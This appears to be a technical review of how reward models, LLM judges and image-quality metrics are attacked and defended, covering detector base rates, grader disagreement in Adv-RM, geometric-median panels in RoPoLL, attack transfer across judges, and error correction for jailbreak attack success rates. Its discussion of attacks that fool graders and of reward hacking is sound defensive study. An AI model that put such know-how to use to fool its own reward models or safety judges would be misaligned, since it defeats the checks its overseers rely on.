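### Base rates

Tests of detectors often use similar numbers of attacks and honest answers, but in most real uses attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submissions are attacks and the detector accepts two thirds of honest work, as the second language model did. It would block 330 of the 990 honest submissions. Even if it caught every attack, only 10 of the 340 submissions it blocked would be attacks, or 2.9%.

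The actual share would probably be lower, because the second language model removed 54% of the successful attacks in the translation test. If it caught the same proportion of the 10 attacks, it would raise about 335 alarms, of which five would be real. A random sample of the same number of submissions would contain three attacks.

If 500 of the 1,000 submissions were attacks, the same detector would raise about 270 correct alarms and 167 false ones, so 62% of its alarms would be correct. A detector can therefore look useful in a balanced test but raise almost entirely false alarms in use, when attacks are rare.

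If 1% of submissions are attacks, a detector that catches all of them can block no more than about 1% of honest work if half of its alarms are to be real. A developer can lower the false alarm rate by raising the threshold, but then more attacks get through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the signal separates attacks from honest work, and perplexity hardly separated them on translations.

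### Disagreement between graders

Disagreement between graders may also signal an attack. If an attack exploits a flaw in one reward model, a second reward model may not share the flaw and would then give the answer a lower score. Researchers usually rescale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then measure disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores for one answer. With two models, this is proportional to the gap between their scores.

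A developer can treat disagreement among graders as a warning sign or subtract it from the reward. For example, three reward models might score one answer 2.5, 2.4 and −1.0, and all score another 1.0. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.3 against 1.0. Subtracting the standard deviation of each answer's scores lowers the first to −0.3, because its standard deviation is 1.6, and leaves the second at 1.0. A language model trained on the adjusted reward gets less reward for exploiting a flaw in only one or two of the reward models.

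In their work on Adv-RM, the method that trains a language model to attack a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues tested how well disagreement between two reward models indicates the quality of an answer. They trained both models on the same data in different random orders, then compared the models' disagreement with the scores of the gold-standard reward model. The correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's answers, so greater disagreement usually meant a worse answer, but only −0.05 on answers from an ordinary language model.

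Disagreement between these two models on ordinary answers therefore gives almost no information about quality. Bukharin and colleagues point out that subtracting it from every reward would add noise to training. They also cite earlier studies in which combining several reward models slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Disagreement seems more useful for detecting extreme cases, which is how Adv-RM uses it when selecting attacks for the training data.

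Even the correlation of −0.70 needs some caution. The attacker had been trained to write answers that the first reward model scores high and the second scores low, so the test contained the kind of attack that causes disagreement. Bukharin and colleagues also use the same symbol for the plain gap between the scores and for a version that gives the second model's score about ten times the weight. If the correlation refers to the weighted version, it mostly shows that the second model recognised bad answers.

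This kind of alarm could have far fewer false positives than the text detectors. If disagreement on ordinary answers followed a normal distribution, only about 2.5% of ordinary answers would exceed Adv-RM's cutoff of 1.96 standard deviations. In the example with 10 attacks among 1,000 submissions, this would give about 25 false alarms, and up to 29% of alarms could be real. The share would reach 29% only if every attack fooled only one of the two reward models, because an attack that fools both causes no disagreement.

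### Panels and the median

Instead of treating disagreement among judges as a sign of an attack, a developer can combine their scores into one. Voting helps only if each judge usually resists the attack and the judges' failures are independent. If an attack fools each judge 30% of the time, it fools a majority of three independent judges 22% of the time and a majority of seven 13% of the time. If it fools each judge 60% of the time, voting makes things worse, with a majority of seven fooled 71% of the time. If all the judges fail on the same answers, the panel fails as often as a single judge.

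When several judges give numerical scores, one manipulated judge can shift the mean more than the median. Verga and colleagues proposed a panel of small judges in 2024 and averaged their scores. Suppose five judges score a poor answer 3, 3, 4, 3 and 10, and the 10 is the result of an attack. The mean is 4.6, but the median is 3. If a faulty program recorded the last score as 100, the mean would rise to 22.6 and the median would still be 3.

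Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, replace the mean with the geometric median. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores:

*ŷ* = the *z* that minimises Σ ‖*z* − *y*ᵢ‖

where *y*ᵢ contains judge *i*'s scores for several attributes, such as correctness and coherence. With one attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With several, it considers all the attributes together, so a judge with an implausible combination of scores has less influence even if each score looks normal by itself.

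The method's main guarantee concerns the breakdown point, the share of judges an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far. One judge is enough to do this to the mean, but the geometric median requires at least half the panel. The conference abstract by Acharya and colleagues describes the method as tolerating up to half the panel, but exactly half is too many when the number of judges is even. A panel of four can therefore tolerate only one bad judge, the same as a panel of three.

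When each judge gives a single score, an attacker who fools fewer than half the judges can still move the median, but only within the range of scores the judges would give without an attack. Suppose those scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the median and mean are both 4. An attack that makes the strictest judge give 10 raises the median to 5 and the mean to 5.6. Fooling the two strictest judges raises the median to 6, and fooling a third can raise it to 10.

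The theoretical argument against the mean is weaker for real judges. Acharya and colleagues prove that the mean's error has no upper limit, but their proof requires scores with no upper limit. If a program accepts only scores from 1 to 10, one judge among five can move the mean by at most 1.8 points, which is still enough to change a close ranking.

### How RoPoLL performed

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three collections of rated answers. They formed panels of three, replaced between 10% and 50% of the individual scores with false ones, and measured how far the combined scores were from the reference ratings. They used four patterns of false scores:

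- all attributes scored zero
- the true scores reversed, so that a poor answer gets high scores
- each attribute set at random to the lowest or highest score
- random values that are often far outside the scale

The geometric median's largest advantage was on the last pattern. With 40% of the scores replaced, its error on one collection was about 9.2, compared with about 4,951 for the mean. But scores in that collection run from 0 to 4, so always guessing 2 would do better than either method, and rejecting impossible scores would remove most of the problem for both. The geometric median does badly here because each score is replaced independently. At a 40% replacement rate, at least two of the three judges are wrong in 35% of cases, and the method can handle only one wrong judge.

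The third pattern gives a more realistic comparison because its scores stay within the scale. With 30% of the scores replaced, a panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the mean. The largest single judge, with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55 with the same share of its scores replaced. The panel's lower error mostly shows the benefit of having other judges' scores to offset a false one, which a single judge lacks, though Acharya and colleagues present it as an advantage over a model 18 times the size.

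A real attack usually tries to raise the score for every attribute. The closest pattern within the scale reverses the true scores, so that poor answers get high ones. For that pattern and for zeros, the two methods' errors differed by at most 0.3 on the panel that the researchers examined in most detail. When there were no false scores, the geometric median was only slightly less accurate than the mean. Its error was 0.01% to 6.4% higher, with a median increase of 0.9%. The mean also did slightly better when the false scores were imprecise but had no consistent bias.

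RoPoLL is therefore well suited to accidental faults. On 33% of the multilingual prompts, the smallest judge, Gemma-4B, returned output that the scoring program could not read, so the program recorded a zero. Such faults may affect only one judge. An attacker, however, submits the same text to every judge and may change several scores at once. Acharya and colleagues did not run real attacks on the panel.

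They did find that the judges were far from independent on ordinary answers. The correlation between two judges' scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.71 on average. For averaging out errors with an equal correlation γ between every pair, *N* judges are worth only

*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)γ)

independent ones. With three judges and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 1.5. A hundred judges would be worth just under two, because the value can never exceed 1/γ. In the experiments, error fell sharply between one judge and three and then levelled off. Scores also correlate when judges correctly recognise the same good answers, so score correlations overstate how often the judges make the same mistakes. But Acharya and colleagues also measured how often the judges' scores were close to the reference on the same answers, and found a similar correlation of 0.45 to 0.53.

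### When one attack fools several graders

A panel of judges resists attacks better when they transfer poorly from one judge to another, and transfer varies with the type of attack. A panel should resist most token sequences optimised on a single text judge, since these seldom worked on other judges in tests by Li and colleagues. It would offer much less protection against their combined attack, which was the strongest against all four judges.

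Maloyan and Namiot report that 22% to 35% of attacks transferred from open models to leading commercial ones, and that attacks fooled mixed committees of seven models 10% to 19% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports transfer rates of 50.5% to 62.6% between open models. In its preliminary experiments, committees from a single model family reduced attack success much less than mixed ones because their members tended to make the same mistakes. A developer who builds a panel from three sizes of the same model may therefore pay three times as much for little extra protection.

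Combining graders from different model families doesn't guarantee protection either. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) tested judges that take both images and text. Image changes optimised on a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also misled GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the attacker had no access to their weights. Changes made on open models also transferred to specialised graders, including a reward model and an image moderation model. Optimised token sequences transfer poorly between text judges, but developers can't assume that all optimised attacks are specific to one model.

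Nearly all judges share some stylistic biases. According to *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), every judge tested gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more italics. Their other preferences differed and sometimes contradicted each other. A panel of judges helps against attacks that exploit the contradictory preferences, because a change that raises one judge's score may lower another's. It doesn't help against attacks that exploit length, since all the judges favor longer answers. Transfer was also asymmetric. An attack developed on judge A could work well on judge B even if attacks developed on B worked poorly on A, so transfer needs to be tested in both directions.

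Adv-RM's attacks transferred poorly between reward models, but this evidence is partly circular. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked Skywork 27B and Nemotron 340B, they used Llama-Nemotron 70B as the second reward model, the one that has to score the attacker's answers low. Attacks on Nemotron 340B were therefore expected to fail on Llama-Nemotron. Attacks on Llama-Nemotron also failed on Nemotron 340B, which is better evidence because the second model in that case was an unnamed in-house one.

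A panel of graders can also be wrong even when no attack targets it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the average score of several safety judges did not clearly correlate with human assessments of the same answers. Taking the median would not solve this, because it removes unusual scores but leaves errors that most of the judges share.

An attacker who knows which graders are on a panel can search directly for text that raises the panel's combined score, instead of relying on attacks that transfer from one grader to another. If the panel uses the median score, the attacker needs to fool only a bare majority of the graders. Training a language model on the combined score can also produce text that fools the panel. A fair test would run such a search against the whole panel and count how often most of its members fail on the same answer.

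## Errors of the judges that score safety tests

In a typical safety test, a tester sends hostile prompts to a language model, a judge labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the tester publishes the share labelled harmful as the attack success rate. The attacks target the model that answers, called the victim model. Even if nobody tries to mislead the judge, its mistakes affect the published rate.

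The judge can be a language model or a simple rule. Garak, a widely used open-source program for automating such tests, uses rules such as keyword matching for 82% of its built-in evaluators. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) had both Garak and Grok-4.1 label the same answers from three models under test. The two disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories. The reported attack success rate could vary by up to 33% in either direction, depending on the evaluator.

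### How errors change the attack success rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it labels harmful. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. If a share α of all answers is truly harmful, the judge correctly flags α × sensitivity and wrongly flags (1 − α) × false-alarm rate. Therefore

measured rate = α × sensitivity + (1 − α) × false-alarm rate

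Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful, so the true rate is 20%. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 15% flags 180 of the harmful answers and 120 of the 800 harmless ones, for a measured rate of 30%. If the victim model starts writing in a different style and the judge's sensitivity falls to 66%, the judge flags only 132 of the harmful answers. The measured rate drops to 25.2%, which makes the model look safer even though it still gives 200 harmful answers.

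With the original error rates, a model that never gave a harmful answer would have a measured harmful-answer rate of 15%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 60% and too low when it is above 60%. The errors also shrink the measured differences between models, so a true difference of ten points appears as 7.5.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal these distortions. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each answer harmfully half the time. A judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it labels 46% of the first system's answers harmful and 60% of the second's. These figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and 90% of the second's, and wrongly flags 16% and 30% of their harmless answers, respectively.

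### Changes of style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested whether style alone affects a judge's errors. A language model rewrote 100 answers with human labels, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels matched the old ones for at least 99% of answers in each style, so the rewriting hardly changed which answers were harmful. The table compares the errors of four safety judges on the original answers and on the stories.

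| Judge | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The largest change was in the false negative rate, the share of harmful answers that a judge misses. It rose by 0.24 for the HarmBench judge, a classifier released with a public collection of harmful requests. The judge's accuracy fell only from 83% to 75% because it also raised fewer false alarms, but missing more harmful answers and raising fewer false alarms both lower the measured rate of harmful answers. If the true rate were 20%, the judge's measured rate would be 35.2% for the original answers and 24.0% for the stories.

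Llama Guard's measured rate of harmful answers would rise rather than fall, from 28.8% to 34.0%, so the same change of style could make a model appear safer when scored by one judge and more dangerous when scored by another. Llama Guard's changes could be due to chance, since each error rate is based on 50 answers and the changes come from only four of them. The HarmBench judge missed 12 more harmful answers, which is less likely to be due to chance. Bullet points had little effect on any of the judges.

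### Changes of victim model, attack and topic

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a much larger set of 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The simplest attack sends the request unaltered, while Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions and keeps the answer that looks most harmful. A separate judge, StrongREJECT, screened the answers, and people labelled only those it flagged. They used a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. An answer that complied counted as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked.

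The researchers report that StrongREJECT flagged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, so only 22% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This figure is calculated from the counts because the researchers attach their percentages to the wrong groups.

They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and victim model. On answers to unaltered requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Accuracy also varied by topic, and answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. A different threshold would not have solved the problem. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful answer from Llama above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

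The researchers conclude that safety judges do only slightly better than a coin flip. This applies to the answers they selected, which were unusually difficult because StrongREJECT had already removed the obvious refusals. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) drew half its samples from answers that most judges had flagged and half from the rest, and found that the HarmBench judge agreed with people 82% of the time in one setting and 90% in the other.

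A judge can be accurate across all answers and still estimate attack success poorly. Suppose 90% of answers are plain refusals, which the judge always labels correctly, and it labels only about 55% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but every answer it flags comes from the other 10%, where it does little better than guessing.

False alarms distort results most when an attack gets many tries, because testers usually count the attack as successful if the judge flags even one answer. If a judge has a false-alarm rate of 1% and its errors are independent, a completely safe model would appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 tries each. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

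### Correcting for precision alone

The correction in that comparison multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. Gao (2026) recommends the same correction in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, which compares the HarmBench classifier with three small general language models on 596 answers, each labeled by three people. The reported figures imply that 270 answers (45.3%) were harmful. The last two columns of the table follow from Gao's sensitivity and precision figures.

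| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Measured rate | Measured rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

A tester could publish an attack success rate of 53% or 3% for the same answers, depending on the judge. Multiplying a judge's rate by its precision works well for the HarmBench classifier but moves the other three judges' rates further from the truth. As Gao acknowledges, this correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful answers that the judge missed.

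Precision also falls when harmful answers are rare. If only 5% of answers were harmful, the HarmBench classifier, with the same error rates, would label about 20% of all answers harmful. Correcting that figure by multiplying it by the 83.5% precision from Gao's sample would still give 16.7%, more than three times the true rate.

Gao's general models had low sensitivity, but larger ones may not. None of Gao's models had more than about seven billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their prompts. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, GPT-4 was 81.4% accurate in the setting where the HarmBench judge was 82.0% accurate.

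### Correcting for both kinds of error

A better correction solves the equation for the true rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the first example, this gives (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes the formula from work on imperfect medical tests. The tester estimates both error rates by having people label a sample of answers, preferably without showing them the judge's verdicts.

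In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for models that process speech and text, people labelled 500 answers without knowing the judge's labels. The judge missed 3 of the 186 harmful answers and flagged 43 of the 314 harmless ones, for a sensitivity of 98.4% and a false-alarm rate of 13.7%. With these error rates, a measured attack success rate of 20% becomes 7.4% after correction. The researchers treat their published rates as upper bounds. This is reasonable as long as the pooled error rates apply to every model and attack, because the measured rate would then be too low only if about 90% or more of the answers were harmful.

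Uncertainty in the judge's two error rates makes the corrected rate uncertain too. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers with human labels, and the judge has the error rates from the first example. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the corrected rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 7.6 points, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of answers. Replacing some of the harmful answers with harmless ones lowers the margin to 6.4 points at best. If the tester instead ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen answers from the test, the margin would be 5.5 points.

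For a single test, the judge may therefore add little. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on using the same number of human labels directly, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. The judge becomes more useful when a tester can reuse one set of human labels across many models and attacks, but this requires the judge's error rates to stay the same across them.

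### When the correction fails

In the example where a change of style lowered sensitivity to 66%, a tester who didn't notice the change would correct the measured rate of 25.2% using the old sensitivity of 90%. The corrected rate would be 13.6%, which is further from the true 20% than the measured rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem in comparisons between models. The formula divides by the gap between sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, so a small gap magnifies any mismatch. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology exam questions, the gap was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Fiedler also tested PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled rate for each model and adjusts it using the judge's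 labels on the other answers. It performed better in simulations but needs separate human labels for every model.

Error rates can also differ by topic. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a system of three automated evaluators agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 jailbreak attempts. It missed 33% of the harmful answers about biology and 11.4% of those about cyberattacks. If 20% of the answers on each topic were harmful and there were no false alarms, the measured rates would be 13.4% for biology and 17.7% for cyberattacks.

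Correcting rates with an error estimate from a small sample can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one false-alarm estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

A measured failure rate of zero is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, used a judge that recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns. If a test contains five harmful answers, a judge with 20% sensitivity has about a one-in-three chance of missing them all. The researchers conclude that a measured rate of zero can't set an upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

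### Proposed remedies

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each victim model and attack. This deals most directly with the failures above, but it takes many labels. Four models, five attacks and 200 labels per combination would require 4,000 labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected more than that, but some of the labels would have to go to answers that no judge flagged, because otherwise nobody can tell how many harmful answers the judges miss.

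*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, ten would include at least one harmful answer 92% of the time. But false alarms on the same request are probably not independent, since for several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

The researchers also offer ReliableBench, the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Restricting the test to these requests raised average accuracy to 70%, from a starting point they report as both 57% and 53%. Some of the gain may disappear on new answers, because they chose the requests using the same data they used to measure it. A test limited to easily judged requests is also a poor measure of harm that is harder to recognise, such as subtle propaganda.

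Rewriting the judge's instructions may not help much. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with their existing tendencies. For example, a tester who wants to count a response as harmful only if it gives usable instructions can't assume a judge will apply that definition just because it is in the prompt.

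Erez and colleagues propose checking the evaluators with another language model, GPT-5.2, and replacing those that do badly. This raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, but these figures mostly measure agreement with GPT-5.2, so they would not reveal mistakes that GPT-5.2 shares with the new evaluator.

Gao recommends using a dedicated classifier rather than a general model and checking it against human labels from the same data. The check matters more than the type of judge, because the HarmBench classifier did well on Gao's sample but missed over a third of the harm in Eiras and colleagues' stories. Both studies found that deliberate attempts to mislead a safety judge can cause far more errors than a change of style, so error rates on ordinary answers understate the worst case.

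## Whether restoring the score restores the quality judgement

A defence can restore an item's original score, restore its place in a ranking, or make the grader's score match human judgement of the item as it now stands, including any damage the attack did to it. It can achieve one of these without the others. Researchers usually measure how close the score comes to its original value, and many also measure the ranking, but they have rarely asked people to rate the items again after the attack.

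### An example with five pictures

Suppose an image-quality metric gives five pictures 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70 points out of 100, which is also the order that people would put them in. Someone attacks all five, and two defences return these scores:

| Picture | Before the attack | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 38 | 35 |
| 2 | 25 | 42 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 65 |
| 4 | 55 | 39 | 80 |
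| 5 | 70 | 41 | 95 |
| Mean error | – | 18 | 25 |
| Rank correlation | – | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Defence A has the smaller mean error, but its scores are a poor guide to quality. A metric that gave all five pictures 40 points would have the same mean error, 18 points. Defence B ranks the pictures perfectly but overrates each one by 25 points, and a defender who learns the size of that shift can subtract it. Rescaling can't fix defence A in the same way, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves picture 2 wrongly in first place.

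Which defence is better depends on the use. Only B works for choosing the best picture. A website that accepts pictures scoring 60 or more should accept only picture 5, but it would accept three pictures with B and none with A.

Averages can also hide a successful attack on a single item. Suppose someone attacks only picture 4, and the defence leaves 25 points of the attack's effect in place. Picture 4 now has 80 points and wins, yet the mean error over the five pictures is only 5 points and the rank correlation is still 0.90. For contests and leaderboards, it would be more useful to report how many places the attacked item gains.

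### Score error and ranking in the purification results

The 2024 benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues contains real cases that resemble defence A. Gaussian blur cut the score error from 60.25% to 18.28%, but the rank correlation with human ratings on attacked images fell from 0.453 to 0.347. JPEG compression did well on both measures, with an error of 10.62% and a correlation of 0.718. Colour quantisation left a larger error than blur (28.90%) but gave a higher correlation (0.645).

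Four of the 17 methods reduced the score error but made the order of attacked images less accurate. These were blur, median blur, sharpening, and shrinking and enlarging the image. Ranking all 17 methods by score error and by how well they order attacked images gives two rankings with a correlation of 0.66. For the 15 methods with adaptive results, the correlation is only 0.49.

Cleaning can leave the ranking worse than it was before the attack, either because the cleaning itself hides differences in quality or because part of the attack survives it. The correlation on images that were cleaned but never attacked separates these two losses. In the table, the first loss is the drop to this correlation from 0.748, the undefended metrics' correlation on unattacked images. The second is the further drop to the correlation on images that were attacked and then cleaned.

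| Purification | Score error | Correlation lost to cleaning | Correlation lost to the attack | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.25% | – | 0.295 | 0.453 |
| JPEG | 10.62% | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.718 |
| DISCO | 8.59% | 0.060 | 0.011 | 0.677 |
| Colour quantisation | 28.90% | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.645 |
| Rotate | 10.73% | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.582 |
| DiffPure | 17.47% | 0.182 | 0.017 | 0.549 |
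| Gaussian blur | 18.28% | 0.179 | 0.222 | 0.347 |

DiffPure removes almost all of the attack's effect on the ranking, while Gaussian blur leaves most of it in place. The two have nearly the same score error and do nearly the same harm to clean images, so a defender who saw only those figures would miss this difference.

The results behind these averages vary a lot between metrics and attacks. The reported spread is 0.20 around blur's correlation of 0.347 and 0.19 around the correlation of 0.453 without a defence, so blur may well help some metrics against some attacks. A better test would compare the two results separately for each metric and attack. The advantage of JPEG compression is much clearer, because the spread around its correlation is only 0.04. The benchmark reports blur at the strength that ranked attacked images best, so an unlucky choice of strength doesn't explain its poor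 result.

The earlier purification study by Gushchin and colleagues similarly found that, for the metric Linearity, one filter could shift scores more than another and still preserve their order better. Gaussian blur shifted scores by an average of 13.8%, with a correlation of 0.471 between the scores before and after. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but keeps its edges, shifted them by 15.1%, with a correlation of 0.731. The FCN colour filter had the largest shift, 40.9%, and a correlation of 0.619. These correlations don't measure agreement with human ratings.

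### Score error and ranking in the smoothing results

The Gushchin and colleagues benchmark also reports both measures for randomized smoothing.

| Smoothing method | Combined by | Score error | Rank correlation, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | Vote | 2.51% | 0.59 |
| With denoiser | Vote | 11.34% | 0.59 |
| With one-step diffusion | Vote | 1.21% | 0.76 |
| DensePure | Vote | 0.97% | 0.76 |
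| Median smoothing | Median | 10.21% | 0.64 |
| Median smoothing with denoiser | Median | 12.57% | 0.75 |

Plain smoothing has a fifth of the error of median smoothing with a denoiser, but a much lower correlation. Some of this contrast comes from how the benchmark measures error. For smoothing, it uses the smoothed score of the original image as the baseline, whereas for the purification errors above it uses the original's undefended score. The smoothing errors therefore leave out any harm that smoothing does to clean images. Plain smoothing does a lot of harm, since its correlation was only 0.63 even without an attack. Gushchin and colleagues conclude that certified methods generally have better errors and correlations than purification, but the two groups' errors are not comparable.

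The voting methods also sort scores into classes, most of them a tenth of the metric's range wide. An attack that raises a score by eight points within its class causes no error. If each class counts as its middle score, an average error of 2.5% could mean that a quarter of the images moved up one class and the rest did not move. The median methods return exact scores, so every small shift adds to their error. But coarse classes do not necessarily ruin the ranking, because the two diffusion methods also use voting and have the highest correlations in the table.

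The table shows that low error and good ranking do not always occur together, but with only ten images for each attack, it is weak evidence about which smoothing method ranks best.

### When a small error does protect the order

Let *b*ᵢ be an item's score before the attack, *a*ᵢ its defended score afterwards, and *e*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ the deviation. Suppose item *i* originally scored higher than item *j*. The two swap places if *a*ⱼ > *a*ᵢ, which is the same as

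*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ

Deviations affect the order of two items only through the difference between them. Defence B's deviations are large but all equal, so no items swap. If we know only that no score deviates by more than Δ in either direction, the worst case is that the lower item rises by Δ and the higher one falls by Δ, which changes the gap between them by 2Δ. Two items can therefore swap only if their original gap is less than 2Δ, and a gap of exactly 2Δ can at worst become a tie.

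In the example, neighbouring pictures are 15 points apart, so a defence that kept every deviation below 7.5 points would be certain to preserve the order. Real collections are much more crowded. If scores are spread evenly over a 100-point range, the share of pairs that are less than 2Δ apart is

1 − (1 − 2Δ/100)²

If the largest deviation is one point, about 4% of image pairs could swap order. The share rises to 38% if the largest deviation is 10.62 points, the average error for JPEG compression, and to 60% if it is 18.28 points, the average error for blur. Real scores tend to bunch in the middle of the range, which puts more pairs at risk, and some images must deviate by more than the average. But most pairs at risk won't swap, because that requires deviations in opposite directions or of very different sizes.

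In the preprint of *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya and colleagues give a lemma that limits the number of ranking errors, which are pairs that the smoothed and original metrics order differently. They list the gaps between all pairs of original scores from smallest to largest and find the first that exceeds the largest deviation. If that gap is number *t* in the list, the smoothed metric supposedly makes at most *t* errors.

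The threshold appears to be too low by a factor of two. Suppose four images have original scores of 0, 1.5, 10 and 11.5, and the largest deviation Δ is 1. The six gaps are 1.5, 1.5, 8.5, 10, 10 and 11.5. The first gap exceeds 1, so *t* = 1 and the lemma allows one error. But the smoothed scores could be 1, 0.5, 11 and 10.5. Each differs from the original by 1, and both close pairs have swapped order, which makes two errors. With 2Δ as the threshold, the first gap above it is the third, and the limit of three errors holds.

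If scores are evenly spread and the largest deviation is five points, the lower threshold puts about 10% of pairs at risk, compared with 19% for the correct one. The mistake does not affect the study's experimental results, because the researchers measured the correlations directly. Even with the correct threshold, the lemma only compares the smoothed metric with the original, which may itself disagree with people.

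### An attack aimed at the ranking

In *Beyond Score Changes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the same relationship in an attack, SMA, that tries to reverse the ranking of a whole set of images. SMA first chooses a target score for each image, then alters the image in small gradient steps until its score is close to the target.

The targets must be far enough apart that small misses don't undo the reversal. For three images with original scores of 3, 2 and 1, the targets 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01 would reverse the order. But if the attack produces 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98, it misses each target by at most 0.03 and the scores return to the original order, with a rank correlation of 1 instead of −1. Yang and colleagues therefore spread the targets out. The targets 0, 3.99 and 5.01 keep the reversed order as long as every score lands within 0.51 of its target, because 0.51 is half the smallest gap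 between targets.

They compared SMA with four older attacks on 232 photographs. The table gives the results for the metric MANIQA. The error is the root-mean-square distance from human ratings on a scale of roughly 100 points.

| Attack | Average change in score | Error against human ratings | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.4 | 0.827 |
| UAP (universal pattern from another metric) | 4.3 | 29.4 | 0.749 |
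| Korhonen and You (made on another metric) | 7.4 | 24.3 | 0.507 |
| OUAP (universal pattern) | 25.6 | 24.7 | 0.182 |
| Perceptual attack | 29.8 | 44.6 | 0.141 |
| SMA | 29.8 | 44.7 | −0.439 |

The perceptual attack and SMA changed the scores by the same average amount and caused almost the same error, but they affected the ranking very differently. The perceptual attack moved images an average of 71 places, about as much as a random shuffle would (77). SMA moved them an average of 110 places, close to the 116 that a complete reversal would produce.

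Under OUAP, the error fell from 27.4 to 24.7 while the rank correlation collapsed. MANIQA ranked the unattacked photographs well, but its scores were far from the human ratings. If most of the scores were too low, a general rise would bring them closer to the ratings while scrambling their order. Someone who checked only the error would conclude that the attack had improved the metric.

SMA raises the scores of poor images and lowers those of good ones. It requires control of the whole set, so a competitor with one entry could not carry it out. It is more useful as a test of whether a defence protects the ranking.

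### When the attack has changed the quality

The correlations in that table use people's ratings of the original photographs. Yang and colleagues assume that these ratings still apply if the attack's changes are too small to notice. But they report that people can easily see the changes made by OUAP, UAP and the Korhonen and You attack. People might rank the damaged photographs differently, so the correlation could have fallen partly because the metric correctly scored visible damage.

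In the example of the five pictures, an outdated rating can reverse the verdict on a defence. Suppose the attack visibly damages only picture 4, and people would now give it 30 points instead of 55. One defence returns the old scores exactly, and another gives picture 4 the 30 points it now deserves.

| | Old score restored (55) | Present quality recognised (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error from old scores | 0 | 5 |
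| Rank correlation with old ratings | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Rank correlation with new ratings | 0.90 | 1.00 |

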